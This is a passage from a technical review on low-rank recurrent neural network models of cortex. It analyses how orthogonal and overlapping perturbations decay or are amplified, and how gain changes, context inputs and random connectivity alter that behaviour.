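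Now set a = 1.5, b = 3 and τ = 100 ms, and give unit 3 a pulse of size 1. This pulse is orthogonal to m, to I and to every principal component with non-zero variance. If the readout uses only unit 1, it is orthogonal to the readout weights too. Unit 3 itself always decays with a time constant of 100 ms, but the response of unit 1 depends on c:

x₁(t) = (2c/3)(e^(−t/2τ) − e^(−t/τ))

With c = 0, unit 1 does not respond. With c = 3, its activity peaks at 0.5 after 139 ms and is still at 0.15 after 500 ms, when less than 1% of the pulse remains in unit 3. With c = 12, the peak is 2, twice the size of the original pulse.

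The effective selection vector is (1.5, 3, 0) in every case. The pattern (2, −1, 0) is orthogonal to both this vector and n, since it lies in the span of m and I and does not involve c. The pattern (0, 0, 1) is also orthogonal to the effective vector, but it is orthogonal to n only if c is zero. In a linear rank-one network of 512 units with one input, the span has two dimensions, and ordinary activity contains no information about how n acts on the other 510 dimensions.

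A similar problem arises with a *latent linear dynamical system*, a statistical model that describes neural activity as a linear projection of a few latent variables. *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network* (2021) compares this model with linear low-rank networks. The model's latent variables evolve by their own equation, which has no term for a displacement of individual neurons outside the projection. Using the model to predict the effect of such a displacement would mean assuming that c is zero.

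### What must be known beforehand

To call a perturbation orthogonal, an experimenter needs to know the change it causes in each unit, the gains at the current state and the full span of the selection vectors, including any parts that ordinary activity never reaches. A complete weight matrix supplies the selection vectors, but a version truncated to its largest terms may miss some, because the omitted terms have their own. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* found that such terms carried correction signals in trained networks. The networks needed them to localise accurately and to handle unfamiliar inputs. The same units and synapses carried both the dominant terms and the corrections, so an experimenter cannot avoid the corrections just by choosing which units to stimulate.

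If the weights are unknown, the direct method is to perturb the units one at a time. In a rank-one network, a small pulse to unit j makes the connections generate activity along m in proportion to ñⱼ, so pulsing all N units gives ñ up to an overall scale. This estimate already includes the gains, but it holds only for the network state in which the experimenter delivered the pulses. These measurements have to be separate from the test of the prediction. If the only evidence that a perturbation is orthogonal is that it faded with time constant τ, that decay cannot also be evidence that orthogonal perturbations fade at that rate.

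## What happens to a perturbation that does overlap

In a rank-one network, a pulse that overlaps with ñ generates activity along m. This activity can last for many multiples of τ, but it can also fade about as quickly as the pulse would in unconnected units, or faster. Overlap with ñ is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a long-lasting response.

### Outcomes for different feedback strengths

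In the rank-one solution, the generated activity is m times q₀(e^(−(1−λ)t/τ) − e^(−t/τ))/λ, where q₀ is the overlap at the time of the pulse. The table gives this multiplier for q₀ = 1.

| λ | After τ | After 3τ | After 5τ | After 10τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
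| 1.2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 2.26 | 6.16 |

**When λ is between 0 and 1**, the generated activity peaks at time −τ ln(1−λ)/λ, about 2τ for λ = 0.8, and then decays with the latent time constant. People usually mean this slow return when they contrast latent dynamics with single-unit decay.

**At 1**, the feedback cancels the leak. The imposed pattern fades, but the activity along m settles at q₀m and stays there, as in the oculomotor integrator. In a nonlinear network, this is true only to first order. For example, if tanh units rest at zero and every entry of m and n is 1, the gains fall slightly as soon as the activity leaves zero. The displacement therefore shrinks, but slowly: a displacement of 0.1 takes about 450τ to halve.

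**Above 1**, the steady state is unstable and the displacement grows until the linearized equation no longer applies. If every entry of n in the same tanh network is 1.2 instead of 1, a small positive push sends each unit's current to about 0.79, and a small negative one sends it to about −0.79. The size of the push affects only how long this takes. The gains in either new state have dropped to 0.57, so λ is 0.68 and the state is stable.

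Modellers use pairs of stable states to hold a decision in memory. *Sub-threshold neuronal activity and the dynamical regime of cerebral cortex* (2024), for example, adds structured connections to a randomly connected model of a motor area, which gives the network two stable states. Neurons selective for "left" and "right" receive different inputs during the instruction and equal inputs during the delay that follows, so the connections have to maintain the choice. A small pulse at either state fades, and the network switches only if a pulse carries the activity across the boundary between the states.

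**When λ is 0**, m is orthogonal to ñ, as it nearly is in the Go-Nogo network, and the connections transmit the pulse only once. *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens, 2025) treats this case separately because the general formula divides by λ. Applying the connectivity matrix twice gives zero, so the multiplier is (t/τ)e^(−t/τ). No time constant in the network is longer than τ, but after 5τ the multiplier is five times the fraction of an isolated unit's displacement that would remain, because the activity started to build up only after the pulse.

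**When λ is below 0**, the connections oppose displacements along m. With τ = 100 ms and λ = −10, such a displacement decays with a time constant of 9 ms. Only a pulse exactly along m decays entirely at this faster rate. Any other pulse also contains a pattern orthogonal to ñ, which fades with the single-unit time constant τ and dominates the end of the response. An experimenter who fits an exponential to the tail would measure τ and could mistake the pulse for an orthogonal one.

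### Growth before decay

The response can be large even when the feedback strength λ is small. Suppose J is k times the outer product of two unit vectors, one along m and one along ñ. Then λ is k times the cosine of the angle between them, so a large k can go with a small λ if the vectors are nearly orthogonal. A pulse of size 1 along ñ produces a recurrent input of size k, whatever the angle.

Bondanelli and Ostojic show that the total activity, measured as the length of the vector δx, can grow after a pulse if and only if the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the connectivity matrix, (J + Jᵀ)/2, exceeds 1. For a rank-one matrix, this eigenvalue is k(1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between m and ñ. If the vectors point the same way, growth requires k > 1, which also makes the network unstable. If they are orthogonal, growth requires k > 2, and the network is stable for any k.

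A matrix whose eigenvectors are not mutually orthogonal is called *non-normal*. Non-normality is often associated with this kind of transient growth, but Bondanelli and Ostojic point out that it is not enough to produce it. In a network with orthogonal vectors (λ = 0) and k = 1.5, a pulse along ñ still generates activity along m, but the imposed pattern fades faster than the new activity builds up, so the total shrinks from the start. With λ still 0 but k = 10, the total grows to 3.7 times its initial size, peaking just before t = τ, and then decays.

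Murphy and Miller (2009) proposed in *Balanced amplification* that cortical circuits use such a mechanism to amplify particular activity patterns. It relies on strong excitation nearly balanced by strong inhibition. Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues analyse a simple version with one excitatory and one inhibitory unit. Both units receive the same recurrent input, which is w times the excitatory activity minus wg times the inhibitory activity. The connectivity matrix therefore has rank one, with m along (1, 1), n along (1, −g) and λ = w(1 − g).

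For example, with w = 5, g = 1.1 and τ = 100 ms, λ = −0.5. A pulse of size 1 to the excitatory unit makes it excite both units, and inhibition then brings both back down. After 81 ms, the excitatory unit is at 1.93 and the inhibitory unit, which received no pulse, is at 1.48. After 500 ms, both are at or below 0.07. The response grows larger than the pulse even though the feedback is negative and no mode has a time constant longer than τ.

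The circuit's response depends strongly on the direction of the pulse. After a pulse of (1, −1), the activity generated by the connections peaks at about 3.1 in each unit. A pulse of (1, 1) decays with a time constant of 67 ms, and a pulse of (1.1, 1), which is orthogonal to n, decays with a time constant of 100 ms. Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues likewise found that noisy inputs were amplified strongly when the noise pushed the two units in opposite directions and weakly when it pushed them in the same direction.

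According to the review *Active filtering* (2025), responses in sensory cortex end within a few tens of milliseconds of the stimulus, as models of balanced amplification predict. This does not establish the mechanism, since a circuit with weak connections would also respond briefly. But because amplified responses can be brief too, a short response is poor evidence that the input missed the recurrent connections.

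### How much a random perturbation overlaps

On average, the squared length of a random perturbation is spread evenly over the N dimensions, so a K-dimensional subspace contains a fraction K/N of it. The component in that subspace therefore has about √(K/N) of the perturbation's length. That is 4% for one selection vector in a network of 512 units, and 10% for a rank-ten network of 1,000 units.

Whether 4% is negligible depends partly on how long the experimenter watches. Suppose the 512-unit network is symmetric, with m along ñ, λ = 0.8 and τ = 100 ms. Almost all of a random displacement decays with a time constant of 100 ms, and the remaining 4% decays with a time constant of 500 ms. The two parts are equal after about 390 ms, when each is about 2% of the original displacement. Before then, the response looks much like single-unit decay. Afterward, it is mostly latent dynamics, although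 detecting it would require precise recordings.

The strength of the connections matters too. In a rank-one network, a random pulse of size 1 typically produces a recurrent input of size k/√N. The connectivity in most low-rank models has a factor of 1/N and vectors with entries of about 1, so k does not grow with the network and the recurrent input becomes negligible as N increases. If k instead grows in proportion to √N, the recurrent input remains comparable to the pulse at any network size, even though random perturbations of large networks are still nearly orthogonal to ñ.

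### Sustained inputs and low-rank suppression

Wan and Rosenbaum study networks with such strong connections in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (2025, revised June 2026). They argue that strong low-rank structure arises naturally when average connection strengths scale as 1/√N, which they consider realistic for cortex. The largest singular values of the connectivity matrix then grow with network size, while those of its random part do not.

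In their main example, the structured part of the connectivity is cuuᵀ, where u is a random vector of length 1 and c = −10. They added a weaker random matrix and compared the network's responses to an input along u and an equally large input in a random direction. The response to the aligned input was over 11 times smaller, an effect they call *low-rank suppression*.

The main reason is simple. A constant input p to a rank-one network eventually produces the displacement

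p + m q_p/(1−λ), where q_p = ñᵀp/N

For an outside input along u, the total input is the outside input divided by 1 − λ. When λ = −10, the divisor is 11, so the recurrent input cancels ten-elevenths of the outside input. An input orthogonal to u has q_p = 0 and is not reduced. When Wan and Rosenbaum drove the network with slowly varying noise in all directions, the activity varied in nearly all of them, but its variance along u was over 132 times smaller than along a random direction.

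A network can respond weakly to a sustained input and still return slowly after a pulse. The sustained response sums the effects of many successive pulses, which can cancel if they change sign. The table compares the two responses in linear networks with connections of strength 10 and no random part. All vectors have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal.

| Connections | Direction of input | Sustained response to an input of size 1 | After a pulse of size 1 |
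|---|---|---|---|
| −10uuᵀ | u | 0.09 | Decays with time constant τ/11 |
| 10uvᵀ | u | 1 | Decays with time constant τ |
| 10uvᵀ | v | About 10 | Grows to 3.7, then decays |
| 10uvᵀ | u − 0.1v | 0.1 | Component along u changes sign at t = τ |
| 10(u₁u₂ᵀ − u₂u₁ᵀ) | u₁ | 0.1 | Rotates, while its size decays with time constant τ |

The input u − 0.1v differs from u by only about 6 degrees, but it produces one-tenth of the sustained response. After a pulse in this direction, the component along u follows (1 − t/τ)e^(−t/τ). It is positive until t = τ and negative afterwards, and the two phases cancel when the input is constant. Wan and Rosenbaum encountered this sensitivity in a network of this kind, where the input u was suppressed only after they added a small correction to it. In a network with strong connections, approximate orthogonality may therefore be far from sufficient.

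Wan and Rosenbaum also asked when noise in all directions produces activity dominated by a few directions. With orthogonal output and selection vectors, one direction carried over 40% of the response variance. The connections turned noise along v into much stronger activity along u, but they could not counteract that activity because u has no overlap with v.

This network differs from the suppressive one in whether the output vectors and the selection vectors span the same space. When they do, the connectivity matrix has equal row and column spaces and is called an *EP* matrix, for "equal projectors". In a network with an EP matrix, all the activity that the connections generate overlaps with the selection vectors, so further feedback can act on it. In a stable network with strong connections, this feedback keeps the activity small. At rank one, the condition means that m and n are parallel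 or antiparallel.

At higher rank, an output vector may be orthogonal to its own selection vector and still overlap with another one. In the rank-two network in the table, u₁ is paired with u₂ and u₂ with −u₁, so the output vectors and the selection vectors span the same plane. Activity rotates within that plane, and the contributions from a constant input cancel one another. Neither mode decays faster than τ, which is why Wan and Rosenbaum argue that eigenvalues are a poor guide to suppression and recommend the matrix of overlaps between the normalized output and selection vectors. If none of this matrix's singular values is close to zero, the network's response to noise in all directions is high-dimensional. They proved this for strong low-rank structure near a stable state. They could not prove the converse, that a singular value near zero always produces low-dimensional activity, but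 all their simulations agreed with it.

The EP condition can arise from ordinary network structure. If units belong to a few populations and average connection strengths depend only on the populations involved, both spaces generally consist of the patterns that are uniform within each population. In a simulated network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, the response to a uniform input was over 13 times smaller than the response to a random one. The two-unit circuit with balanced amplification is an exception because both of its units receive identical recurrent input, which reduces the rank to one and leaves m and n pointing in different directions.

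Wan and Rosenbaum also tested suppression in a model of an epidemic among 637 high-school students, with connections from measured social contacts. A perturbation along the main output direction of the effective connectivity, which accounts for the epidemic's current state, had less than a tenth of the effect of a random one. They found no suppression when they took the direction from the original contact matrix. The model is not a neural network, but the results show that suppression can depend on whether the direction comes from the raw or the effective connectivity.

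A symmetric rank-one network with strong connections can be stable only if its feedback is negative, because λ must stay below 1. With weaker connections, it can also be stable with positive feedback. For c = 0.5, the steady-state formula gives a response to an aligned input twice as large as the response to an orthogonal one, and Wan and Rosenbaum's simulations confirm that such a network amplifies aligned inputs. For c = −0.5, the aligned response is only a third smaller than the orthogonal one. The size of low-rank suppression in a given network therefore depends on the strength of the connections and cannot be inferred from low rank alone.

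### Responses to continuous noise

Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues study linear networks with the weaker, 1/N-scaled connections and drive them with fast random noise. If all the noise arrives along one input vector orthogonal to n, the network behaves as if it had no connections, so the prediction for orthogonal perturbations also holds for continuous input.

If every unit receives independent noise, the activity varies in all N directions. In a rank-one network, the variance along the N − 2 directions orthogonal to both m and n is the same as in unconnected units. Within the plane of m and n, the variance is higher in one direction and lower in another. In a rank-R network, the connections can change the variance in up to 2R dimensions.

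The connections only generate activity along the output vectors, but the selection vectors still appear in the variance because noise in each unit has two effects. Noise in unit i changes that unit's activity directly, and it also changes the activity of every other unit j through the connections, in proportion to mⱼnᵢ. Both effects come from the same noise, so they are correlated, and the pattern of correlations depends on n as well as m.

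For orthogonal m and n with k = 2, their formula gives a variance 3.4 times that of unconnected units in the most amplified direction, which lies mostly along m, and 0.59 times in the most suppressed direction, which lies mostly along n. The variance along m itself is three times the unconnected value because noise in other directions, especially along n, keeps generating new activity along m. A pulse along m would still fade with time constant τ, so high variance in a direction is not evidence that a pulse in that direction would last.

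As λ approaches 1, the variance in the amplified direction grows without limit, because the network accumulates noise faster than it loses it. When m and n point in opposite directions, only suppression remains. Between these extremes, amplification and suppression occur together, even if λ is positive. Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of Wan and Rosenbaum, whose scaling restricts stable symmetric networks to the suppressive end of this range.

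Independent noise could also help experimenters find the selection vectors, because it can reveal parts of n that ordinary task activity leaves hidden. If the noise covers only some directions, the correlations reveal only the projection of n onto them. Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues also warn that when recordings include only a fraction of the units, existing methods tend to overestimate how symmetric the connections are. The estimated n would then be too similar to m, and a perturbation designed to be orthogonal to it could overlap with the real n.

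## How small and how brief the perturbation must be

A small orthogonal perturbation leaves the recurrent input unchanged. A larger one changes the gains, and therefore the strength of the feedback on the activity already in the network. This effect grows with the square of the perturbation's size and is much more disruptive when the perturbation is sustained than when it is a pulse.

### The second-order term

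In the tanh network where every entry of m is 1 and every entry of n is 1.2, each unit has a current of 0.79 and a firing rate of 0.66 at the positive steady state. Suppose a pulse raises the current by 0.5 in half the units and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half. All the gains are equal, so the pulse has zero overlap with ñ. But tanh flattens as the current rises, so firing rates increase by only 0.20 in the first half and decrease by 0.38 in the second. The average rate drops, and the recurrent input to every unit falls from 0.790 to 0.685.

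The linearized equation misses this drop because it treats each gain as constant. The next term in the expansion of φ includes the change in gain:

φ(x* + δx) ≈ φ(x*) + φ′(x*)δx + ½φ″(x*)δx²

Here φ″ is the curvature of φ, the rate at which the gain changes with the current. The recurrent input along m⁽ʳ⁾ then changes by

(1/N)[ñ⁽ʳ⁾ᵀδx + ½ Σⱼ nⱼ⁽ʳ⁾φ″(xⱼ*)δxⱼ²]

For an orthogonal perturbation, the first term is zero, but the second is usually nonzero. In the example, the second term predicts a drop of 0.112, close to the actual 0.105. For a pulse one-tenth the size, it predicts a drop of only 0.001.

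The second term contains squares, so reversing the sign of the pulse does not change it. An experimenter can therefore separate the two effects by delivering each pulse once with each sign and averaging the responses. The response caused by an accidental overlap with ñ cancels in the average, while the gain effect remains.

### A large network with a random perturbation

A network with Gaussian connectivity shows how the gain effect develops over time. Let φ(x) = erf(√π x/2), an S-shaped function similar to tanh, with slope 1 at zero. If the units' currents have mean zero and variance V, their average gain is 1/√(1 + πV/2). Let the entries of m and n be jointly Gaussian with mean zero, m with variance 1, and the covariance of m and n equal to 1.5. Now add a random perturbation of variance s² that is independent of both vectors. The currents have variance κ² + s², and in a very large network

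τ dκ/dt = −κ + 1.5κ/√(1 + π(κ² + s²)/2)

The perturbation enters only through its variance, which appears in the denominator and lowers the average gain. Beiran and colleagues describe the latent variables of such networks as interacting through "gain-modulated effective couplings". Here the only such coupling is from κ to itself.

Without a perturbation, the network has stable states at κ = 0.89 and κ = −0.89, where the average gain of two-thirds exactly offsets the factor of 1.5. The latent time constant at these states is 1.8τ.

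After a pulse, the perturbation shrinks as e^(−t/τ), so its variance shrinks as e^(−2t/τ). A sustained input with the same pattern builds up as 1 − e^(−t/τ) and stays. The table shows the results of integrating the equation numerically from κ = 0.892, where s starts at 1 for the pulse and levels off at 1 for the sustained input.

| Time | s after the pulse | κ after the pulse | κ under the sustained input |
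|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| τ | 0.37 | 0.814 | 0.852 |
| 2τ | 0.14 | 0.832 | 0.751 |
| 3τ | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.649 |
| 5τ | 0.007 | 0.880 | 0.495 |
| 10τ | below 0.001 | 0.891 | 0.295 |

The pulse displaces a typical unit by 1, more than the typical current at the steady state (0.89), but κ falls by only 9%, reaching its lowest point after about τ. By then most of the perturbation's variance has decayed, and κ starts to recover at the slower latent rate. After about 4τ, the remaining shift along m is larger than what is left of the pulse. A precise recording would therefore show a slow tail, even though the pulse had no first-order overlap with ñ.

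With s = 0.1, the largest drop in κ would be about 0.1%, which few experiments could detect. With s = 10, κ would fall to about 0.23 after 2.5τ and then recover. The right-hand side of the equation is proportional to κ, so κ cannot cross zero, and no pulse of this kind can switch the network to its other stable state. But in a finite network, a random pulse always overlaps with n somewhat by chance, and this overlap could push a small κ across zero.

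In a network of 512 units with n = 1.5m, the first-order effect of that accidental overlap and the second-order gain effect are initially about equal for a random pulse with s = 0.08. For smaller pulses, the overlap usually dominates.

With **the sustained input** on, by contrast, a non-zero steady state requires κ² + s² = 0.80, so κ settles at √(0.80 − s²). If s² exceeds 0.80, the only steady state is κ = 0. For a general covariance c above 1, the limit is s² = (2/π)(c² − 1). This equals κ² at the unperturbed state, so the non-zero state disappears once the perturbation is as large as the activity it disturbs.

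Networks with long latent time constants are the easiest to disturb in this way. Lowering the covariance from 1.5 to 1.1 lengthens the latent time constant from 1.8τ to 5.8τ and lowers the limit on s from 0.89 to 0.37.

The collapse can be slow. At s = 1, κ is still above half its original value after 5τ, and its final decay has a time constant of about 15τ. In a simulation that ends too early, the state could appear to have survived. If the input stops before κ reaches zero, κ grows back to the state it came from, unless noise has changed its sign. A long orthogonal input can therefore erase a choice that a network stores in the sign of κ, although the network would recover from a short pulse of the same size.

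Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found the same loss of gain when the extra activity came from inside the network. Random connections added activity in directions orthogonal to m, which smoothed the nonlinearity and reduced κ. They also found that outside inputs tend to suppress chaotic activity whatever their angle to m and n. A sustained input can therefore still change the network's dynamics when it is orthogonal to the selection vectors.

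### When the operating point moves

When the unperturbed activity changes, so does ñ, and even a very small pulse that starts orthogonal can acquire an overlap. If ñ(t) is the gain-weighted selection vector at time t, the first overlap to appear is

ñ(t)ᵀδx(0)e^(−t/τ)/N

Because the pulse decays exponentially, a later rotation of ñ affects it less. A large rotation at τ acts on 37% of the pulse, while the same rotation at 5τ acts on less than 1% of it.

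In the three-unit network with m = (2, 1, −1) and n = (3, −3, 1.5), the pattern (1, 1, 0) is orthogonal to ñ when all gains are 1. If τ = 100 ms and the gains stay at 1, the displacement 181 ms after a small pulse in this pattern is 0.16 of the pulse in units 1 and 2 and zero in unit 3. If an outside input halves the gain of unit 1 at 100 ms after the pulse, the displacement at 181 ms is instead about (0.05, 0.11, 0.05), because the connections have started to feed back what remains of the pulse. Unit 3, which the pulse missed, is then as far from its unperturbed course as unit 1.

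The risk depends on why the overlap was zero. Here, the contributions of two units cancelled, so a change in either gain made the overlap nonzero. A random perturbation that is independent of the connections and the ongoing activity has an average overlap of zero with every ñ along the trajectory. Its actual overlap changes with the gains but stays small in a large network. Perturbations designed to cancel exactly at one state therefore need more caution than random ones.

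### Perturbing rates instead of currents

Neither the second-order term nor the moving ñ matters if the perturbation acts on the firing rates r in the other form of the model, which the memory simulations with 100 added units used:

τ dr/dt = −r + φ(Jr + I)

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* calls this the "leaky firing-rate" form and the standard one the "leaky current" form. Suppose a pulse changes r by δr, with zero overlap with every n. Then Jδr = 0, so the argument of φ stays the same, and so does the drive to every unit. Subtracting the unperturbed run from the perturbed one leaves

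τ dδr/dt = −δr

This equation is exact for a pulse of any size and along any trajectory, even if the outside input changes, as long as all units have the same time constant. The latent variable in this form is κ = nᵀr/N, and its equation contains only κ and the input.

The prediction therefore also holds for networks that sustain their own irregular activity, even though ñ moves in them. The networks in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* use the firing-rate form, so orthogonal perturbations decay with time constant τ, and only differences in the latent variables can grow.

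In the current form, a pulse would usually change κ slightly. If the latent dynamics were chaotic, with differences growing at a rate of 0.1/τ, a change of 0.0001 would grow to about 1 after roughly 90τ, long after the pulse itself was gone.

The difference between the forms is surprising because they are mathematically equivalent. According to *RNNs of RNNs* (2021), Miller and Fumarola showed in 2012 that the firing-rate form becomes the current form when x = Jr + b, where b is the outside input smoothed with time constant τ. This works even if J has no inverse, provided the initial conditions match.

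The conversion also explains the difference. A change in r that is orthogonal to every n does not alter Jr, so it does not appear in x. Conversely, a change in x outside the span of the output vectors cannot come from r, so it must come from b, where it fades as e^(−t/τ) while acting inside φ. A pulse to the currents in one form therefore corresponds to a fading outside input in the other, and an outside input can change the gains in either form.

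Anyone simulating a perturbation therefore has to decide where to apply it.

| What the simulation changes | Condition for no change in feedback | Valid for large perturbations? |
|---|---|---|
| The state x in the current form | Zero overlap with every ñ | No |
| The state r in the firing-rate form | Zero overlap with every n | Yes |
| The outside input I in either form | Zero overlap with every ñ | No |

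In the third case, a strong, brief input can displace x by any amount, but φ limits how far it can move r. With tanh units and τ = 100 ms, an input lasting 1 ms can change a firing rate by at most about 0.02. A stronger input saturates the units instead of enlarging the pulse, and can also break the orthogonality. The two forms share their steady states, so sustained inputs have the same steady-state effects in both. In the large network above, the limit of s² = 0.80 applies to both forms.

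The form depends on whether φ is applied before or after multiplication by J, not on the symbol used for the state. *JEDI* (2026), a method for fitting networks to neural recordings, uses r for neuron activity, but its equation contains Jφ(r), so it is in the current form.

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* simulates an orthogonal change that acts inside φ in the firing-rate form. The simulation altered the output vectors of a network storing two binary values, to model how neurons' tuning changes over time. A change orthogonal to n with a standard deviation of 0.8 preserved all four memory states but moved them closer to zero, whereas a change of only 0.1 within the span of the selection vectors destroyed all four.

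Lower gain would explain the shift towards zero. In the large network above, adding independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.8 to m would reduce κ from 0.89 to 0.70. Unlike a sustained input of fixed size, this disturbance shrinks along with κ, so it cannot eliminate the state.

### Context inputs in trained networks

Trained networks use the gain effect. In *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) studied a task in which rats hear a series of clicks that differ in location and pitch. Depending on the context, the rat must judge whether more clicks came from the left or the right, or whether more were high or low. The researchers trained 100 rank-one networks of 512 units on a version of this task. Each network received two stimulus inputs and a context input that stayed on throughout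 the trial.

The context inputs had almost no overlap with n, so they were sustained, nearly orthogonal perturbations. They still determined which stimulus the network accumulated. The effective coupling from a stimulus to the latent variable is the overlap between n and the stimulus vector after each entry of that vector is multiplied by its unit's gain. In the first context, this coupling was large for the first stimulus and negligible for the second, and in the second context the pattern was reversed.

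In the two-population networks of Valente and colleagues, the context A input pushes one population into the flat part of φ. These units carry the overlap between stimulus B and n, so stimulus B no longer reaches the feedback. The context B input blocks stimulus A in the same way, by acting on the other population. When the researchers silenced one population, the network accumulated stimulus A in both contexts. When they silenced the other, it accumulated stimulus B in both. Lowering every gain by the same factor could not produce this switch, because it would weaken both stimuli equally.

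Context inputs can also work without being orthogonal to the selection vectors. For a related task, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed a rank-two network in which each context input lies along a direction shared by an output vector and its selection vector. The connections feed this input back, and it shifts the threshold a stimulus must cross. A context-dependent response alone is therefore not evidence that an orthogonal input is changing the gains.

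In the rank-one networks of Zhang and colleagues, a click in the irrelevant feature is nearly an orthogonal perturbation. It remains visible in the population activity, but the network does not accumulate it, and it should fade with the single-unit time constant of 100 ms. If the context changed before the click had faded, the network would accumulate what was left of it. With an instantaneous switch and perfect accumulation, the network would accumulate 37% of a click that came 100 ms before the switch and 5% of one that came 300 ms before. The real fractions should be smaller, because the context input takes about 100 ms to build up.

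Zhang and colleagues found that the selection vector in these networks was the same in both contexts and that only the representation of the stimulus changed. This does not contradict the rule that ñ changes with the gains, because they measured changes in firing rates, which already include the gains. (They credit the proof that the selection vector is fixed at rank one to earlier work by Pagan and colleagues.)

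An experimenter who can measure firing rates can estimate n for a rank-one network in one context and use that estimate in the other. They still have to measure the response to stimulation in each context, because the same injected current can produce a different pattern of firing rates.

At higher rank, the direction that leads to a lasting response can change with context even in firing-rate coordinates. Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network of 30,000 units in which each stimulus first drives an intermediate latent variable, which then drives the decision variable. Context changes only the second step. A click in the irrelevant feature therefore overlaps with a selection vector and produces recurrent activity that fades without affecting the decision.

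Because of the extra step, a change of context has more time to alter a click's effect. Under the same assumptions as before, a click 100 ms before the switch would have 74% of its usual effect on the decision variable, and a click 300 ms before it would have 20%. A small pulse whose firing-rate pattern is orthogonal to all three n's would be safe in either context, because the connections would not feed it back at any step.

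Zhang and colleagues also trained 3,892 networks without a limit on rank. The more dimensions the connectivity had, the more the networks relied on changing the selection vector instead of the stimulus representation (rank correlation 0.92). When the selection vector changes between contexts, a pulse orthogonal only to the vector measured in one context could have a lasting effect in another.

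## What a full-rank remainder and other kinds of unit do to the decay

The derivation also assumed exactly low-rank connectivity and the same leak in every unit. Adding random connections to the low-rank part slows the decay of a typical perturbation. Other kinds of unit can slow the decay, speed it up or make it depend on the input.

### Random connections spread the time constants

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic use a remainder gχ, where the entries of χ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/N, and g sets their strength. At the zero state, where every gain is 1, the linearized equation for a rank-one network becomes

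τ dδx/dt = −δx + gχδx + m(nᵀδx)/N

For a perturbation orthogonal to n, the last term starts at zero, but the random connections still return some input.

In a large network, the eigenvalues of gχ evenly fill a disc of radius g in the complex plane. The rank-one term leaves the disc in place and adds one eigenvalue at nᵀm/N, which is visible if it lies outside the disc. With the leak included, the N − 1 eigenvalues that were all at −1/τ spread over a disc of radius g/τ around that point. The slowest of these modes has the time constant τ/(1−g), which is 2τ at g = 0.5 and 5τ at g = 0.8. Above g = 1, the disc extends past zero and the state is unstable in many directions.

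Few modes decay nearly as slowly as the slowest one. At g = 0.8, about 13% of modes have time constants longer than 2τ, about 1% longer than 4τ, and half decay faster than τ.

At other steady states, lower gains weaken the random connections along with the structured ones. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic calculate the radius as g times the root-mean-square gain. In the large Gaussian network with covariance 1.5, the average gain at the non-zero states is two-thirds, with or without the random part, and the root-mean-square gain is 0.73. At g = 0.8, the radius is 0.58 and the slowest mode has a time constant of 2.4τ, about half its value at the zero state. At g = 1.2, the zero state is unstable, but the radius at the non-zero states is 0.88. Small perturbations there still fade, the slowest with a time constant of about 8τ.

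### How fast a typical perturbation fades

A typical perturbation is a mixture of all the modes. To find how its size changes, one can sort the response by the number of times the activity has passed through the random connections:

δx(t) = e^(−t/τ)[δ + (gt/τ)χδ + (gt/τ)²χ²δ/2! + …]

Here δ is the displacement at the time of the pulse. In a large network, multiplying a pattern by χ gives a pattern of about the same length in a new direction, nearly orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The squared lengths of the terms therefore add up:

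mean squared size = e^(−2t/τ) Σₖ [(gt/τ)ᵏ/k!]² = e^(−2t/τ) I₀(2gt/τ)

The sum defines the modified Bessel function I₀, which equals 1 at zero and grows almost exponentially for large arguments. Taking the square root gives the typical size, e^(−t/τ)√I₀(2gt/τ).

Mehlig and Chalker derived the formula for g = 1 in *Statistical properties of eigenvectors in non-Hermitian Gaussian random matrix ensembles* (1999), using an approximation for large matrices. Erdős, Krüger and Renfrew proved it for g up to 1, averaging over all directions of the pulse, in *Power law decay for systems of randomly coupled differential equations* (2017). Their proof doesn't require the entries of χ to be Gaussian, but it covers only times that are short compared with a small power of N.

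That network has no low-rank part. In *Properties of networks with partially structured and partially random connectivity*, Ahmadian, Fumarola and Miller (2013) derived the average response when the connectivity is any fixed matrix plus a random one. If the fixed matrix has rank one and the pulse is orthogonal to n, the fixed matrix affects the result only through an average over all N directions. Unless the structured connections are very strong, its contribution to that average is of order 1/N, so the Bessel formula still holds.

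The table gives the remaining size as a percentage of the original pulse.

| Time | No random part | Typical, g = 0.5 | Typical, g = 0.8 | Slowest mode, g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 37% | 41% | 49% | 82% |
| 3τ | 5% | 11% | 24% | 55% |
| 5τ | 0.7% | 3.5% | 14% | 37% |
| 10τ | 0.005% | 0.24% | 4.3% | 14% |

The decay always begins at the single-unit rate, because the random connections take time to act, and then it slows. At g = 0.8, the momentary time constant is about 2τ at time τ and 3.5τ at time 3τ, and it later approaches 5τ. The time constant obtained by fitting a single exponential to the response would therefore depend on the recording length.

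For g = 0.8, a typical perturbation is at 24% after 3τ. It would be at 14% if the network had the same eigenvalues as gχ but mutually orthogonal eigenvectors. The decay is slower because the random matrix is non-normal, and activity passing from one pattern to the next adds to the total.

Ahmadian and colleagues point out that their formulas fail if someone tailors the pulse to the particular random weights. Bondanelli and Ostojic's growth condition implies that, for a purely random matrix, some pulses grow before they decay once g exceeds about 0.71. Such a pulse can also be orthogonal to n, because orthogonality imposes few constraints. An experimenter who searches for the most effective stimulus could find one, but a randomly chosen pulse would almost never be close to one.

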